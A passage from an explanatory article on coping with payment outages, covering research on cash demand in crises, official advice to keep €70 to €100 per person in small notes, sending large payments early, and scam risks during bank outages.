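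Of the other ways to pay, cash has the fewest causes of failure in common with cards. Faella and Zamora-Pérez studied demand for cash during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Greek debt crisis, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Iberian blackout. In the month after the invasion, the flow of new banknotes in five nearby euro countries was about 36% higher than they would have expected without it. During the blackout, withdrawals rose well above normal in the parts of Spain that still had power, even though cards presumably still worked there.

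This is good evidence that people want cash in a crisis, but it doesn't measure how much having cash helped them. The argument that cash is useful in a blackout depends more on the fact that banknotes work without electricity or a connection. But people can only spend cash if shops are open and willing to take it, and many small shops in Spain had closed.

Official advice is to keep a modest amount of cash. Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland have recommended €70 to €100 per person, according to The Connexion's *European Central Bank recommends keeping €70*. The ECB study suggests enough for about 72 hours of essential needs, which would make those amounts roughly €23 to €33 a day. Sweden and Norway have adopted similar measures, according to ot.gr's *ECB Urges Households to Keep Cash as a Crisis Safeguard* (2025), which gives no amounts for them. Banco de España's *How do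 we pay when the power goes out?* recommends a small amount for immediate essential purchases.

Small notes are more useful than large ones, because a shop with no power may struggle to give change. Keeping much more cash at home than the recommended amount increases the risk from theft and would let Ruth pay a scammer's courier without going to the bank.

None of these would have helped Emily McAllister, whose house payment was too large to cover with €100 in cash or a spare debit card. When a bank can't send a large payment, the customer usually has to wait, so it helps to send it a day or two before the deadline where possible. If wages arrive late, a second card is no use when both accounts are empty, but enough savings for a few days' spending will help a household cope.

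Criminals can also exploit an outage. Barclays warned its customers of this during the January failure and expected more reports of fraud in the following weeks. If Ruth can't log in, a call from an account thief offering help will seem more believable. She can find out what is wrong more quickly from the bank's status page than from its phone line. On the day of the Barclays outage, three times as many customers as usual were trying to get through by phone.
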